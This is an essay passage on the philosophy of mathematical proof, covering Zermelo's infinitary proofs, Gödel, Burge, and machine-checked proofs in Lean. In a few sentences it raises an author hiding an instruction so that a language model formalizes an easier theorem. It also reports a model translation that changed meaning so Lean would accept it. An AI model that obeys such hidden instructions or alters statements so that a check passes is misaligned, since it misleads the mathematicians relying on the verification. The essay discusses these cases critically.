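| 2 | 3 is prime, and 5 is prime, and 3 + 5 = 8 | all three parts are true |
| 3 | 8 is a sum of two primes | at least one pair of numbers is as level 2 requires |
| 4 | Every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes | level 3 holds for 4, 6, 8, 10 and all the rest |

The verifications for all the even numbers, together with level 4, form an infinitary proof. Every proposition at level 0 is true, and each higher one follows from those below it. The proof has infinitely many branches, but every path back from the conclusion ends within four steps.

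No person can survey this proof. Someone who checked one even number per second would get through about 31 million in a year, with infinitely many left. A proof checker cannot accept it either, because the checker must first test every step, and the last step has infinitely many premises. The checker can accept a derivation for 8, or for any other particular even number, but even a very long list of such cases is not a proof for all even numbers, on Zermelo's definition or anyone else's.

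There may also be a finite derivation of the conjecture from the axioms of arithmetic, which a checker could accept. But the infinitary proof exists whenever the conjecture is true, even if no formal system that people use contains a finite one. If the conjecture is false, some even number is not a sum of two primes, and a person or a program can show this by trying finitely many pairs.

### Why the view does not favour people or machines

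Zermelo's definition requires neither surveyability nor formal derivability. A correct formal derivation is still valuable, because its last line follows from the axioms, but it is only one finite record of a dependency that would exist without it. A ten-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis would record the same fact as the 17 million lines of Lean, namely that the hypothesis follows from the axioms, though the difference in length would matter to whoever had to check them.

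Zermelo's view is therefore of little help to either side in the dispute about how people come to know a theorem. A checker's acceptance and a referee's report are both evidence that a dependency holds. The strength of that evidence depends on how often programs and referees make mistakes, which has nothing to do with the definition of proof. In 1935 Zermelo himself wrote that it was not yet clear how far, or with what aids, an infinitistic proof could be made evident to a finite understanding.

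### Skolem's objection

The Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem thought that mathematicians had only finite systems of signs and should accept the consequences. In a 1923 paper he considered Zermelo's axioms for set theory in a first-order language, which can generalize about the objects in a domain but not about arbitrary collections of them. He proved that if these axioms are consistent, they are true in some countable domain, meaning one whose objects can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

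This seems paradoxical, because the axioms imply that some sets are uncountable. Skolem explained that a set is uncountable in a domain if the domain contains no numbering of its members, though one may exist outside it. He concluded that notions like uncountability are relative, and in 1929 he wrote that only "a pure dogma" could introduce anything absolutely uncountable.

This is a problem for Zermelo because his proofs presuppose definite infinite domains. If people can describe a domain only with finite signs, and the description always fits some much smaller domain too, it is hard to say which one they have in mind. Zermelo rejected this starting point. Ebbinghaus (2010) explains in *Zermelo s1931b* that Zermelo refused to accept the first-order version of his axioms and assumed that all subsets of a set exist, however anyone forms them. But this assumes that people are entitled to speak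 of all subsets, and Skolem was asking what entitles them to. The problem affects the Goldbach example less because the whole numbers are countable, but the example still requires an infinite conjunction, which a strict finitist will not accept as a definite proposition.

In October 1937 Zermelo tried to refute Skolem mathematically, in a three-page manuscript that he never published. Let M be a countable set, such as the whole numbers, and K the collection of all its subsets, which is uncountable. If Skolem is right, a "meagre" countable collection K′ can stand in for K. Zermelo's argument runs as follows:

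1. Assume that the union of any sets in K′, however many, is also in K′, and that the same goes for their common part.
2. For each member of M, take the common part of all the sets in K′ that contain it. These common parts divide M into separate blocks.
3. Every set in K′ is a union of blocks, and every union of blocks is in K′.
4. If there are finitely many blocks, K′ is finite. If there are infinitely many, K′ is as large as K. So K′ cannot be countably infinite.

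For example, if K′ contains only the empty set, the even numbers, the odd numbers and all the numbers, there are two blocks and 2² = 4 sets. (Step 2 also requires K′ to contain the complement of each of its sets, which the manuscript does not mention.)

Van Dalen and Ebbinghaus locate the mistake in the first step, where Zermelo used unions of arbitrary collections. Skolem's countable domain contains the unions only of those collections that are themselves in the domain, so his theorem stands. They suggest that the manuscript is both a plain error and a demonstration that no countable continuum can occur in set theory as Zermelo understood it. Zermelo's definitions of proof do not depend on the failed argument. Without that argument, though, he could oppose Skolem's conviction only with his own, which a finitist has no reason to share.

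### Gödel and the claim that every proposition is decidable

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to formal systems that contain enough arithmetic and have a suitable list of axioms. If such a system proves only truths, some true sentence of arithmetic has no proof in it. Less than a week after the Bad Elster meeting, Zermelo wrote to Gödel that he had found a gap in the argument. Gödel sent a long, polite reply. According to Pogonowski, Zermelo's main mistake was to confuse formulas with the names of formulas.

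Zermelo replied on 29 October (in English in *Zermelo s1931d*, 2010) that he now understood Gödel better. He thought that Gödel had restricted the provable propositions to a countable collection while leaving the others uncountable, so some had to be undecidable. This is still wrong. All the formulas of Gödel's system are finite strings of signs, so they are countable too, and Gödel proved his result by constructing a particular sentence that is true if and only if the system does not prove it.

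Zermelo's broader conclusion, that no single finitary system captures what a proof is, survives the mistake. He inferred it from a point Gödel accepted, that a stronger system can decide the sentences a weaker one leaves open. He told Gödel he preferred to start with a general scheme that never needed extending and in which all propositions really were decidable.

Zermelo's claim that every proposition is decidable is compatible with Gödel's theorem, because "decidable" has a different meaning here. In Zermelo's system every proposition is true or false, and there is an infinitary proof of it if it is true, or of its negation if it is false. This gives no method for finding out which it is. Gödel's theorem is about finite derivations and remains true of them.

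The logician R. Gregory Taylor (2002) discusses a difficulty with this claim in *Zermelo's Cantorian Theory of Systems of Infinitely Long Propositions*. In Taylor's reconstruction, the propositions form levels, like the sets in a hierarchy that Zermelo had described in 1930. The conjunction of all true propositions up to a suitable level is itself true, but both it and its proof are too large for the system that stops at that level. A higher level has room for both, but the same problem recurs there. Taylor calls this "Zermelo incompleteness" and compares it to the problem of the collection of all sets, which is too large to be a set. So every proposition is decidable at some level of the hierarchy, but there is no last level. This fits awkwardly with Zermelo's assurance to Gödel that his scheme would not need to be extended.

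### The later revival of infinitary logic

Infinitely long formulas predate Zermelo's theory. In *Focus on infinitary reasoning*, a journal issue edited by Griffiths and Paseau (2022), Michael Bevan traces them to nineteenth-century logicians who treated logic as a kind of algebra, where infinite sums were familiar. Even Skolem used them early in his career. They went out of favour as logicians came to think of logic as a language, because people speak only in finite sentences.

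Zermelo's papers had little influence at the time. In 1941 he wrote to the logician Paul Bernays that an intrigue by the Vienna school, represented by Gödel and the mathematician Hans Hahn, had kept his Bad Elster talk from being discussed. He added that he had lost the desire to lecture on foundations. He hoped people might one day rediscover his work.

In the 1950s Alfred Tarski, Leon Henkin and Carol Karp began to study infinitary languages systematically, and in the 1970s Jon Barwise developed a version that Pogonowski considers one of the closest to Zermelo's ideas. These logics now have practical uses. As Phokion Kolaitis explains in the issue edited by Griffiths and Paseau, first-order logic cannot express that a network is connected. An infinitary formula can say this by stating that between any two points there is a path of length one, or of length two, or of length three, and so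 on.

Modern infinitary logic has derivations with infinitely many lines, and one of its rules allows a conjunction to follow from infinitely many earlier lines, as in the last step of the Goldbach proof. Unlike Zermelo's theory, it keeps its rules for derivations separate from its definition of truth, so logicians can ask whether every logically valid sentence has a derivation. Every such sentence does if conjunctions and disjunctions have at most countably many parts, but this fails for some larger languages. The revival of infinitary logic showed that infinitary proofs can be exact mathematical objects, but it did not establish Zermelo's belief that ordinary proofs are really infinitary.

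### Proofs that nobody can possess

In 1944 Gödel dismissed infinitely long propositions as a fiction whose meaning "can be understood only by an infinite mind". The same complaint applies to infinitary proofs, because people prove things to one another and can't do so with a proof that nobody can possess.

Zermelo's best reply is his example of mathematical induction. To prove that every whole number has some property, a mathematician shows that 1 has it and that if any number has it, so does the next. This gives an infinite series of propositions, each resting on the one before. Zermelo regarded the whole series as the proof and pointed out that people easily see that it works. He saw no fixed limit to what they could come to understand in this way.

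A. C. Paseau gives a more everyday example in the same 2022 issue. Suppose a woman learns that Bob is neither of her parents, none of her grandparents, none of her great-grandparents, and so on without end. It follows that Bob is not her ancestor. Most readers will see this at once, even though no finite number of the premises is enough to establish it, since Bob could always be a more distant ancestor.

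In both examples, a single pattern covers all the cases, and a few lines can convey it. The infinitary proof of Goldbach's conjecture has no such pattern. Each even number has its own pair of primes, and a reader cannot infer the next pair from the pairs for the first million numbers. Anyone who found a general reason why there is always a pair could write it down as a finite proof.

Wesley Wrigley, also writing in that issue, comes to a similar conclusion about arithmetic as a whole. One can start with the standard axioms, add a statement that they are consistent, then another that the enlarged system is consistent, and continue through infinitely many stages and beyond. Solomon Feferman showed that a process of this general kind can eventually prove every truth of arithmetic. But to follow it, people would have to recognize which numbers encode the right stages, and Wrigley argues that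 it would be a miracle if they could.

So the complaint is right that most infinitary proofs will never teach anyone anything. Whether it also counts against Zermelo's definition depends on whether a proof is something that people do. In a 2001 mailing-list message, *Zermelo and Gentzen/Infinitary proof*, R. Gregory Taylor described Zermelo's proofs as mental scans of a hierarchy of propositions, but acknowledged that this was his own idea and that for Zermelo the proof is the system of propositions itself. A scan needs a mind to carry it out, and no human mind could scan infinitely many propositions one by one, but the system doesn't depend on anyone scanning it.

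A more serious objection is that the definition leaves almost no difference between proof and truth. Zermelo accepted this, and wrote in 1932 that every true proposition is also provable. But mathematicians who ask whether Goldbach's conjecture has a proof want to know whether there is an argument that could settle the question for them, not just whether the conjecture is true. Zermelo's theory is more convincing as an account of what has to hold for an ordinary proof to be correct than as a definition of what mathematicians mean by "proof". Even in that weaker form it is an answer to Tymoczko's claim that the four-colour theorem changed the concept of proof, since the theorem follows from the axioms in the same way whether a person or a computer does the calculations. It is not an answer to his other claim, that people who rely on a computer know the theorem only by experience.

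## The view that a machine check is enough for knowledge

On this view, people can know a theorem because a proof checker has accepted a derivation of it, even if nobody has read the derivation. Many defenders of the view also claim that such knowledge is a priori. Tymoczko argued only against this stronger claim.

The weaker claim fits how people treat machines in everyday life. A shopkeeper whose till has added up forty prices knows the total, though she has not added them herself. For the Riemann hypothesis, the argument runs as follows:

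1. If every step of a formal derivation obeys the rules, its conclusion follows from the axioms.
2. The kernel accepts a derivation only if every step obeys the rules.
3. The kernel has accepted a derivation whose conclusion is the Riemann hypothesis.
4. So the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms.

People can convince themselves of step 1 by thinking about the rules and test step 2 by reading the kernel, which does not get longer when the derivation does. Step 3 is a report of something that happened on a computer. None of these steps requires anyone to read 17 million lines. But kernels have had faults, and a formal statement can differ from the one people meant, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence that the kernel is correct and that the formal statement is the intended one.

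### Finding a proof and checking it

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord defended this view against Tymoczko in 2007. They thought the 1976 proof had given people the false impression that computer proofs always depend on large amounts of software written for each proof. In their view, people had confused searching for a proof with checking one.

Factoring shows the difference between finding an answer and checking it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take many tries, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them in a minute and see that they are right. It doesn't matter whether the numbers came from a lucky guess or a computer program, and nobody needs to understand the program, even if it is enormous and badly written.

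A formal derivation corresponds to the two factors. One program searches for a derivation and writes it out, and a separate program, the checker, tests it. The checker rejects any invalid derivation, so a fault in the search program does no more harm than a faulty tactic. Arkoudas and Bringsjord concluded that people need to trust only the checker, which is a fixed, small and simple program. They used Gonthier's Coq formalization of the four-colour theorem as their main example because people also use Coq for many other proofs.

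The distinction matters more now that AI systems do the searching, because nobody can say in detail how a trained neural network reaches its answers. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, imagine a network that has learned from examples to sort maps into those that need only four colours and those that need more. Even if the network had never made a mistake in tests, its answer for a new map would be the same kind of evidence as a good weather forecaster's prediction. If the network writes out a derivation instead, people can run a checker on it. They understand what the checker does, and could in principle say at any moment which inference it is testing and against which rule. Duede and Davey conclude that people can know the theorem by running the checker, even if the derivation is too long for anyone to read.

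### Why some philosophers call this knowledge a priori

Arkoudas and Bringsjord argued that the justification people get from a machine check is not fundamentally different from what they get by surveying a proof. Checking a formal derivation by hand means following an algorithm, a list of instructions that leaves nothing to judgment. Someone with unlimited time, paper and patience could check a derivation of any length this way. A machine can run the same algorithm, and they argued that this does not change the kind of support the check gives to the conclusion.

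An obvious objection is that people who rely on a machine check must believe that the machine worked properly, which they can learn only from experience. But someone who checks a derivation by hand also depends on having followed the instructions properly. Detlefsen and Luker had used this similarity to argue that both methods give empirical knowledge. Arkoudas and Bringsjord instead concluded that if checking by hand gives a priori knowledge despite this dependence, so can checking by machine.

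Arkoudas and Bringsjord limited the claim in two ways. A proof, in their sense, establishes that the premises entail the conclusion, and how people know the premises is a separate matter. They also granted that people have to believe that the formal system is consistent and that its rules preserve truth, but pointed out that these are conceptual questions with little connection to computers.

Whether the label "a priori" fits depends on its definition. Philip Kitcher holds that a priori knowledge must be infallible and immune to later evidence, and therefore that mathematical knowledge is not a priori. By his standard, neither a checker's verdict nor a careful reading of a long proof gives a priori knowledge. Tyler Burge, whose work Arkoudas and Bringsjord acknowledged as a precedent, has a less demanding definition.

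### Burge on memory, testimony and computers

Burge calls whatever makes a belief well founded its "warrant", and counts a warrant as a priori if its force does not come from sense experience. As Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, such a warrant can be fallible, and experience can overturn it, for instance by showing that the thinker was not functioning normally. Burge also distinguishes justifications, which involve reasons, from entitlements. A person is entitled to rely on an ability if it is reliable in normal conditions, whether or not she has evidence that it is. For example, a child can know there is a dog in the room by looking, without having studied eyesight.

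Burge (1993) begins *Content Preservation* with Descartes's remark that a reader can know that the last link in a long deduction connects with the first, even though she cannot take in all the links at once, because she remembers having gone through them. Burge agrees with Descartes that this is demonstrative knowledge, and he considers it a priori. He thinks that memory is "purely preservative" here, which means that it "introduces no subject matter, constitutes no element in a justification" (quoted by Malmgren in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*). It keeps an earlier conclusion available, together with the support that the conclusion already had. When a mathematician on page 40 uses a lemma from page 3, she relies on it directly, without arguing that she remembers proving it, that her memory is usually good, and that the lemma is therefore probably true.

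Burge extended this to testimony. Under his Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to believe what others present as true unless they have a reason not to. Graham gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. Rick has to hear her words, but on Burge's 1993 view hearing them only triggers Rick's understanding, much as a diagram can help a reader grasp a proof without being evidence for it. Rick's knowledge rests on Sally's, so it is a priori too. Burge thought most people first knew the Pythagorean theorem this way.

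In 1998 Burge applied the idea to computers. Duede and Davey, who accept his argument, contrast it with Tymoczko's. Burge holds that people infer the theorem from the mathematical reasoning the computer carried out for them, not from the reliability of programs. Appel and Haken had to test their programs, but the tests only established that the machine could do this reasoning. Duede and Davey note that, strictly, the argument covers only the reducibility of the configurations.

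Burge later changed his mind about testimony. He had inferred that a listener's warrant does not depend on perception, because she can sometimes keep it even when she has misperceived the utterance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he came to think that this is possible only because people presume on a massive scale that perception is reliable. He now regards his earlier view as a large mistake and holds that all knowledge from testimony is at least minimally empirical, though he has kept the Acceptance Principle. The same reason seems to apply to a computer's output, which people also have to read. If so, Burge's argument still supports the claim that people can know a theorem from a checker without first proving the checker reliable, but not that this knowledge is purely a priori.

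### The comparison with a long human proof

A referee might spend six months on a 300-page proof and, by the last day, have forgotten most of the steps. She still has her ticks in the margin and remembers being satisfied with each chapter. If she knows the theorem is true, she knows it partly because she has a record that the steps were checked, and the user of a proof checker has that kind of record too.

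Some philosophers think the referee's knowledge is not a priori either. Roderick Chisholm held that a long deduction does not give a priori knowledge, because the reader has to rely on memory. David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith (Christensen, 1997) criticized Burge's comparison of memory with testimony. According to Lawlor's (2002) summary in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, they object that memory reconstructs the past and so brings in an a posteriori element. If these philosophers are right, Tymoczko was correct that people know the four-colour theorem a posteriori, but wrong that this sets it apart from other theorems with long proofs.

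The referee still differs from the user of a checker because she once followed each step herself, and her memory preserves the support that each step had then. Nobody has ever followed the 17 million lines, so memory has no such support to preserve. Testimony doesn't supply it either, because on Burge's account Rick can know that 65,537 is prime only if someone in the chain that leads to him had good grounds.

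A defender of checkers can answer that checking a formal step requires no insight, because the insight went into choosing the rules. Someone who sees that modus ponens preserves truth sees this for every use of the rule, including the millions they will never read. Anyone who doubts a particular line can also open the file and inspect it, which Rav's oracle would not allow, though no one can inspect every line.

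On this answer, a checker's report is better than an unsupported assertion, but it is still not equivalent to remembering having followed the proof. We still learn from experience that the machine accepted the file. So there is a strong case that the report gives us knowledge, but only a weak one that this knowledge is purely a priori. This distinction matters little because, as Prawitz noted, a posteriori knowledge need not be less secure.

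### The Standard View

Another argument for checkers comes from the Standard View, which holds that an informal proof is correct when it indicates a formal derivation. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes a version by the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, who called a proof rigorous when it "is (or could be) written out" as a series of inferences from the axioms of set theory, each by a stated rule. The view needs the words "or could be" because published proofs are informal. Hamami therefore states it as the claim that a proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one.

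If this is right, a referee who approves a paper has judged from the prose that a derivation exists, without seeing it. A proof checker tests the whole derivation. So anyone who accepts the Standard View and thinks a referee can know a theorem by reading its proof should think a successful machine check is at least as good a basis for knowing it. This matters most to people who care about reliability, such as Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

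Not everyone accepts the Standard View. The mathematician Michael Harris calls it the "Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism". But the claim about knowledge requires only that a derivation from true axioms by sound rules has a true conclusion, and someone who rejects the Standard View can still agree with that. Without the Standard View, defenders of checkers lose only the argument that a checker does the referee's job more thoroughly. Some criticism of the Standard View also concerns matters other than justification. Weatherall and Wolfson, for example, say they are mainly interested in the other roles that proofs play in mathematics.

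### The objection from rule-following

Tanswell and Berg (2025) argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that proofs written by language models can never give people properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They grant that people may have other good reasons to believe such results, just as people do when an expert vouches for a theorem. To argue that reliability alone is not enough, they cite Rabin's test for large primes, now known as the Miller–Rabin test, which Womack also cites. Each round of the test passes a composite number with a probability of at most 1/4, so a composite number has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing twenty independent rounds, but passing them does not prove that a number is prime.

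Their main argument adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as addition for all the numbers people have added so far and different results for larger ones. No list of past sums can show whether someone has been using addition or quus. Language models learn from finitely many examples, so a model may have learned a pattern that matches addition in every case anyone has tested but differs in the next. Tanswell and Berg imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5.

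They acknowledge that the same puzzle arises for people, but reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such deviations to be rare and easy to correct. Models already respond in strange and arbitrary ways, so such deviations are a real possibility in models.

People who hold this view do not think that human checking solves the problem. A mathematician who checks a model's work is what the writer Cory Doctorow calls a "reverse centaur", a person who watches over a machine that does the real work. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and this gets harder as models improve and errors become rarer. Mathematicians have also learned to look for the mistakes that other mathematicians make, but a model may make a mistake in a routine passage that any competent author would get right.

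A proof checker does not get tired, but Tanswell and Berg point out that a language model must first translate the informal proof into formal language. The model may produce a trivial statement that no longer corresponds to the theorem, or add an extra assumption. An author seeking undeserved credit might even hide an instruction in the text telling the model to translate an easier result. If people then have to inspect the formal version, they are again "reverse centaurs", people who assist a machine.

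This is a serious objection to using a checker to certify an informal proof, and there is already an example. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. They stress that Lean can accept a translation even if the original argument is wrong, because the translating system can change the meaning to produce something Lean will accept.

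The objection is much weaker against someone who wants to know only whether the theorem is true. Suppose people have settled the formal statement, and a model that has learned a deviant version of addition writes the derivation. If it writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, the kernel rejects the line because it uses the library's definition of addition, not the model's. A deviation that never leads to a rejected line does not harm the result. Tanswell and Berg themselves quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who makes this point about theorems that people have already stated. Their answer about translation applies to the statement and its definitions, which people must still check, but not to the millions of lines in the derivation.

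Tanswell and Berg say that their puzzle is not a general sceptical argument. It depends on positive reasons to expect strange behaviour, which come from the way developers train language models. Someone could also ask how we know that a kernel will go on applying modus ponens correctly, but programmers wrote its rules down instead of training it on examples, and other people can read those rules.

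The comparison with the Miller–Rabin test also fails at an important point. The test can pass a composite number even when the computer and the program work correctly, whereas a correctly written kernel on a working computer never accepts an invalid derivation. There is still some probability that the hardware or the program is faulty, but mathematicians who check proofs by hand also make mistakes, and this does not make their method probabilistic.

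### The objection from authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes mathematical claims verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of new results, many with Lean code, and people treated the problems as solved that same day. Friedman says he does not know these results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

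Friedman's standard comes from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman thinks mathematicians, unlike most people, can be this strict. He gives the example of a straight line and a circle, which meet in at most two points. Someone who tries to refute this by picturing a line crossing a circle three times will end up convinced it is true. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step. Friedman regards Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic. He finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for a human one, because people sharpen their own ideas by attacking them.

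That is a good reason to study proofs, but it doesn't show that people who rely on Lean lack knowledge. Appeals to authority are fallacious when there is no good reason to trust the authority. Burge's principle offers limited help in telling good appeals from bad ones. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) presents the problem: on Burge's account, a believer need not know that her source is reliable. She could therefore accept the word "verified" on any web page by default.

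Defenders of proof checkers can better answer the charge that they are deferring to an authority by giving evidence that the checker is reliable. People have read the kernel and used it for years, and anyone with the proof file and a suitable computer can repeat the check, even with a different checker. An expert's opinion can't be tested this way. But all of this evidence comes from experience, so the more someone relies on it, the less plausible it is that she knows the theorem a priori. Most people would accept that, since they care more about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true than about whether they know it a priori.

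### Ordinary reliance on published theorems

Both objections also apply to the ordinary practice of citing published theorems. A mathematician who uses a theorem without reading its proof has not convinced herself of it, so by Friedman's standard she does not know it. The standard is consistent, but it implies that mathematicians do not know most of the mathematics they use.

Readers also cannot assume that someone else has checked a proof. *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* quotes two Fields medalists. Vladimir Voevodsky said that a technical argument by a trusted author is "hardly ever checked in detail" if it looks like arguments known to be correct. Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs and said that, as far as he knew, every group studying the theory had stopped before reaching it.

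Tanswell and Berg's argument about deviant concepts does not apply to human authors, as they intended. But their standard of mathematical justification excludes the word of an expert, so people who cite those authors do not meet it. They also discuss the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof takes up thousands of pages by many mathematicians, more than any one person can survey. Even mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, though they think experts could easily fix them. Someone who accepts this theorem on trust has less reason to be confident of every step than someone who accepts a derivation that a sound kernel has passed.

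OpenAI's release allows a small comparison between the two kinds of trust. Xena reports that about 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with Lean code, and that by November OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, none of which had code. This is weak evidence that checking works. Even if Lean made no difference, all three would lack code by chance about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17), and papers that share an error are not independent cases.

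Friedman could still point out that the author of a published theorem has normally gone through the argument and found it convincing, while no person has done this for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This difference doesn't count against relying on the checker, because for a proof of that length a machine check of every step is at least as good evidence as one author's conviction. But the author has some idea of why the theorem is true, which the user of the checker lacks.

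## The view that a proof must give people understanding

Many mathematicians value a proof more for explaining why a theorem is true than for making them certain that it is. Some go further and say that an argument nobody can understand is not a proof.

This demand differs from surveyability, because a reader can check every line of an argument and still not see why the theorem holds. Suppose two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares. Then so is their product. For example, 5 = 1² + 2² and 13 = 2² + 3², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One formula proves the general rule:

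(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check that (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)² by multiplying out both sides, which each give a²c² + a²d² + b²c² + b²d². Even after this check, the formula looks like a coincidence. It holds because a² + b² is the squared distance from (0, 0) to the point (a, b), and multiplying two points as complex numbers also multiplies their distances from (0, 0). The product of (a, b) and (c, d) is the point (ac − bd, ad + bc), whose squared distance is the right-hand side of the formula.

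Kevin Buzzard's test of understanding, which he gave to Fortune (2026), is whether a person can work out a piece of mathematics again from its main idea alone. For example, someone who knows how to multiply complex numbers can rederive the formula whenever she needs it, while someone who has only multiplied out the brackets has to memorize it.

### The social process behind accepted theorems

The best-known early statement of this view comes from a dispute about software. In the 1970s some computer scientists hoped to make programs trustworthy by formally proving that each one meets its specification, much as mathematicians prove theorems. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied that this comparison misunderstands mathematics. They argued that a proof does little by itself to make mathematicians confident of a theorem, and that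 their confidence comes from what other people then do with the proof.

A mathematician first explains a new proof to colleagues at a blackboard. If they find it interesting and believable, she writes it up, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal, where referees read it. Readers who believe the published proof restate it in their own terms, producing new versions. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Other mathematicians generalize the theorem, use it in their own proofs and connect it with other fields. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing in the 1960s to prove a theorem in set theory, hardly anyone understood his proof. Logicians then restated forcing in more familiar terms, and it became a routine subject for graduate students.

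De Millo and colleagues also thought that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors, though their own example shows that this process can fail badly. An American team and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about a homotopy group, an algebraic object that topologists use to study shapes. The teams exchanged proofs, and each had strong reason to find a mistake in the other's calculations, but neither could. The dispute progressed only when a third team obtained a new proof that agreed with the Americans' result.

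De Millo and colleagues argued that formal verifications cannot go through this process. Nobody runs into a friend's office with one or will ever read it, so people must believe it blindly or not at all. The researchers imagined a programmer who gives a verifier 300 lines of code and comes back to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for a real program.

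Proof checkers have since accepted derivations hundreds of times longer. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of refereeing and machine proof, concludes that the 1979 paper was right that proofs are accepted through a social process but wrong about where that process would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel to check proofs and asked instead whether the formal statement was the right one. De Millo and colleagues also expected nobody to want to read or reuse anyone else's verification, but the Mathlib community does both. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people who formalize mathematics understand it better and that their code records this understanding. His argument applies best to code that people have written or at least worked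 through, and nobody has done either with the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

The 1979 account also sets a standard that most human mathematics does not meet. It cites an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, of which only "a tiny fraction" are ever understood and believed by any sizable group. If a theorem had no proof until such a group understood it, most journal articles would contain no proofs.

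A defender of this view could weaken it to require only that people be able to understand a proof and that at least its author does. Most published proofs pass this test, and the Riemann hypothesis code so far does not. But what people can understand changes as they find better explanations. Few mathematicians could follow Cohen's proof at first, and it would be strange to say that it became more of a proof as the textbooks improved. The test works better as a measure of how useful a proof is to people at a given time than as a definition of proof.

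### Specification, regress and utility

Two of the three authors, Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, returned to the subject in November 2026, a month after OpenAI released its 722 papers. In *The Industrialization of Noise* they write that an unreadable machine product "fails to function as a proof at all". Machines can now produce arguments at almost no cost, but people's attention is still limited, and De Millo and Lipton deny that companies are entitled to it. They challenge the companies to choose one result, submit an abstract to an American Mathematical Society meeting and send someone who can answer the audience's questions.

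They give three arguments, which they call specification, regress and utility. The first is that someone must translate a problem into formal definitions before a program can check a solution, and a bad translation leads to a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Their example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hollow has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no definition that excluded such solids, and mathematicians argued for another hundred years before they had one.

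No program can take over this task entirely. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that a program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. To test whether the formal statement matches an informal question, someone would first have to formalize the question, and the same doubt would then arise about that formalization. The doubt ends only when a person judges that the formal version means what she had in mind.

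This difficulty is real, but it concerns the statement and its definitions, which people can discuss without reading the derivation. It also isn't limited to machine-generated proofs, since Euler's trouble arose with a proof that people wrote and read.

The regress argument is that a proof checker must itself be checked, and so must whatever checks it. De Millo and Lipton say a user of Lean must trust the language model, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the kernel and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that reading a program's code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that compile and run it may be at fault. They also report that in 2026 Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem. Since any statement follows from a contradiction, a single false result in a shared library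 could undermine everything built on it.

The list is longer than it needs to be, because the kernel checks whatever the language model writes, so nobody has to trust the model. De Millo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as a sign that the whole process is fragile, but according to Xena, the three retracted papers had no Lean code.

Faults in the kernel are a better reason for concern. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) confirms that the number of faults found in Lean and other checkers rose briefly that year, as AI models became good at finding bugs. Breitner, who works on Lean, responded by writing a formally verified checker, which the Lean community used on the Riemann hypothesis proof. Something must still check the proof that this checker is correct, so the regress continues, but people have to take less on trust. The regress argument is about confidence,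 so better checkers can resolve it without giving anyone understanding.

De Millo and Lipton's utility argument applies even if the specification is perfect and the checker has no faults. In their view, a proof is useful because other people can apply its techniques to different problems. If a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it, they say, its utility is "effectively zero", and knowing that a machine has solved the problem is like knowing the trillionth digit of π. They point out that mathematicians often honour second proofs. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after the first proof, when the theorem's truth was no longer in question.

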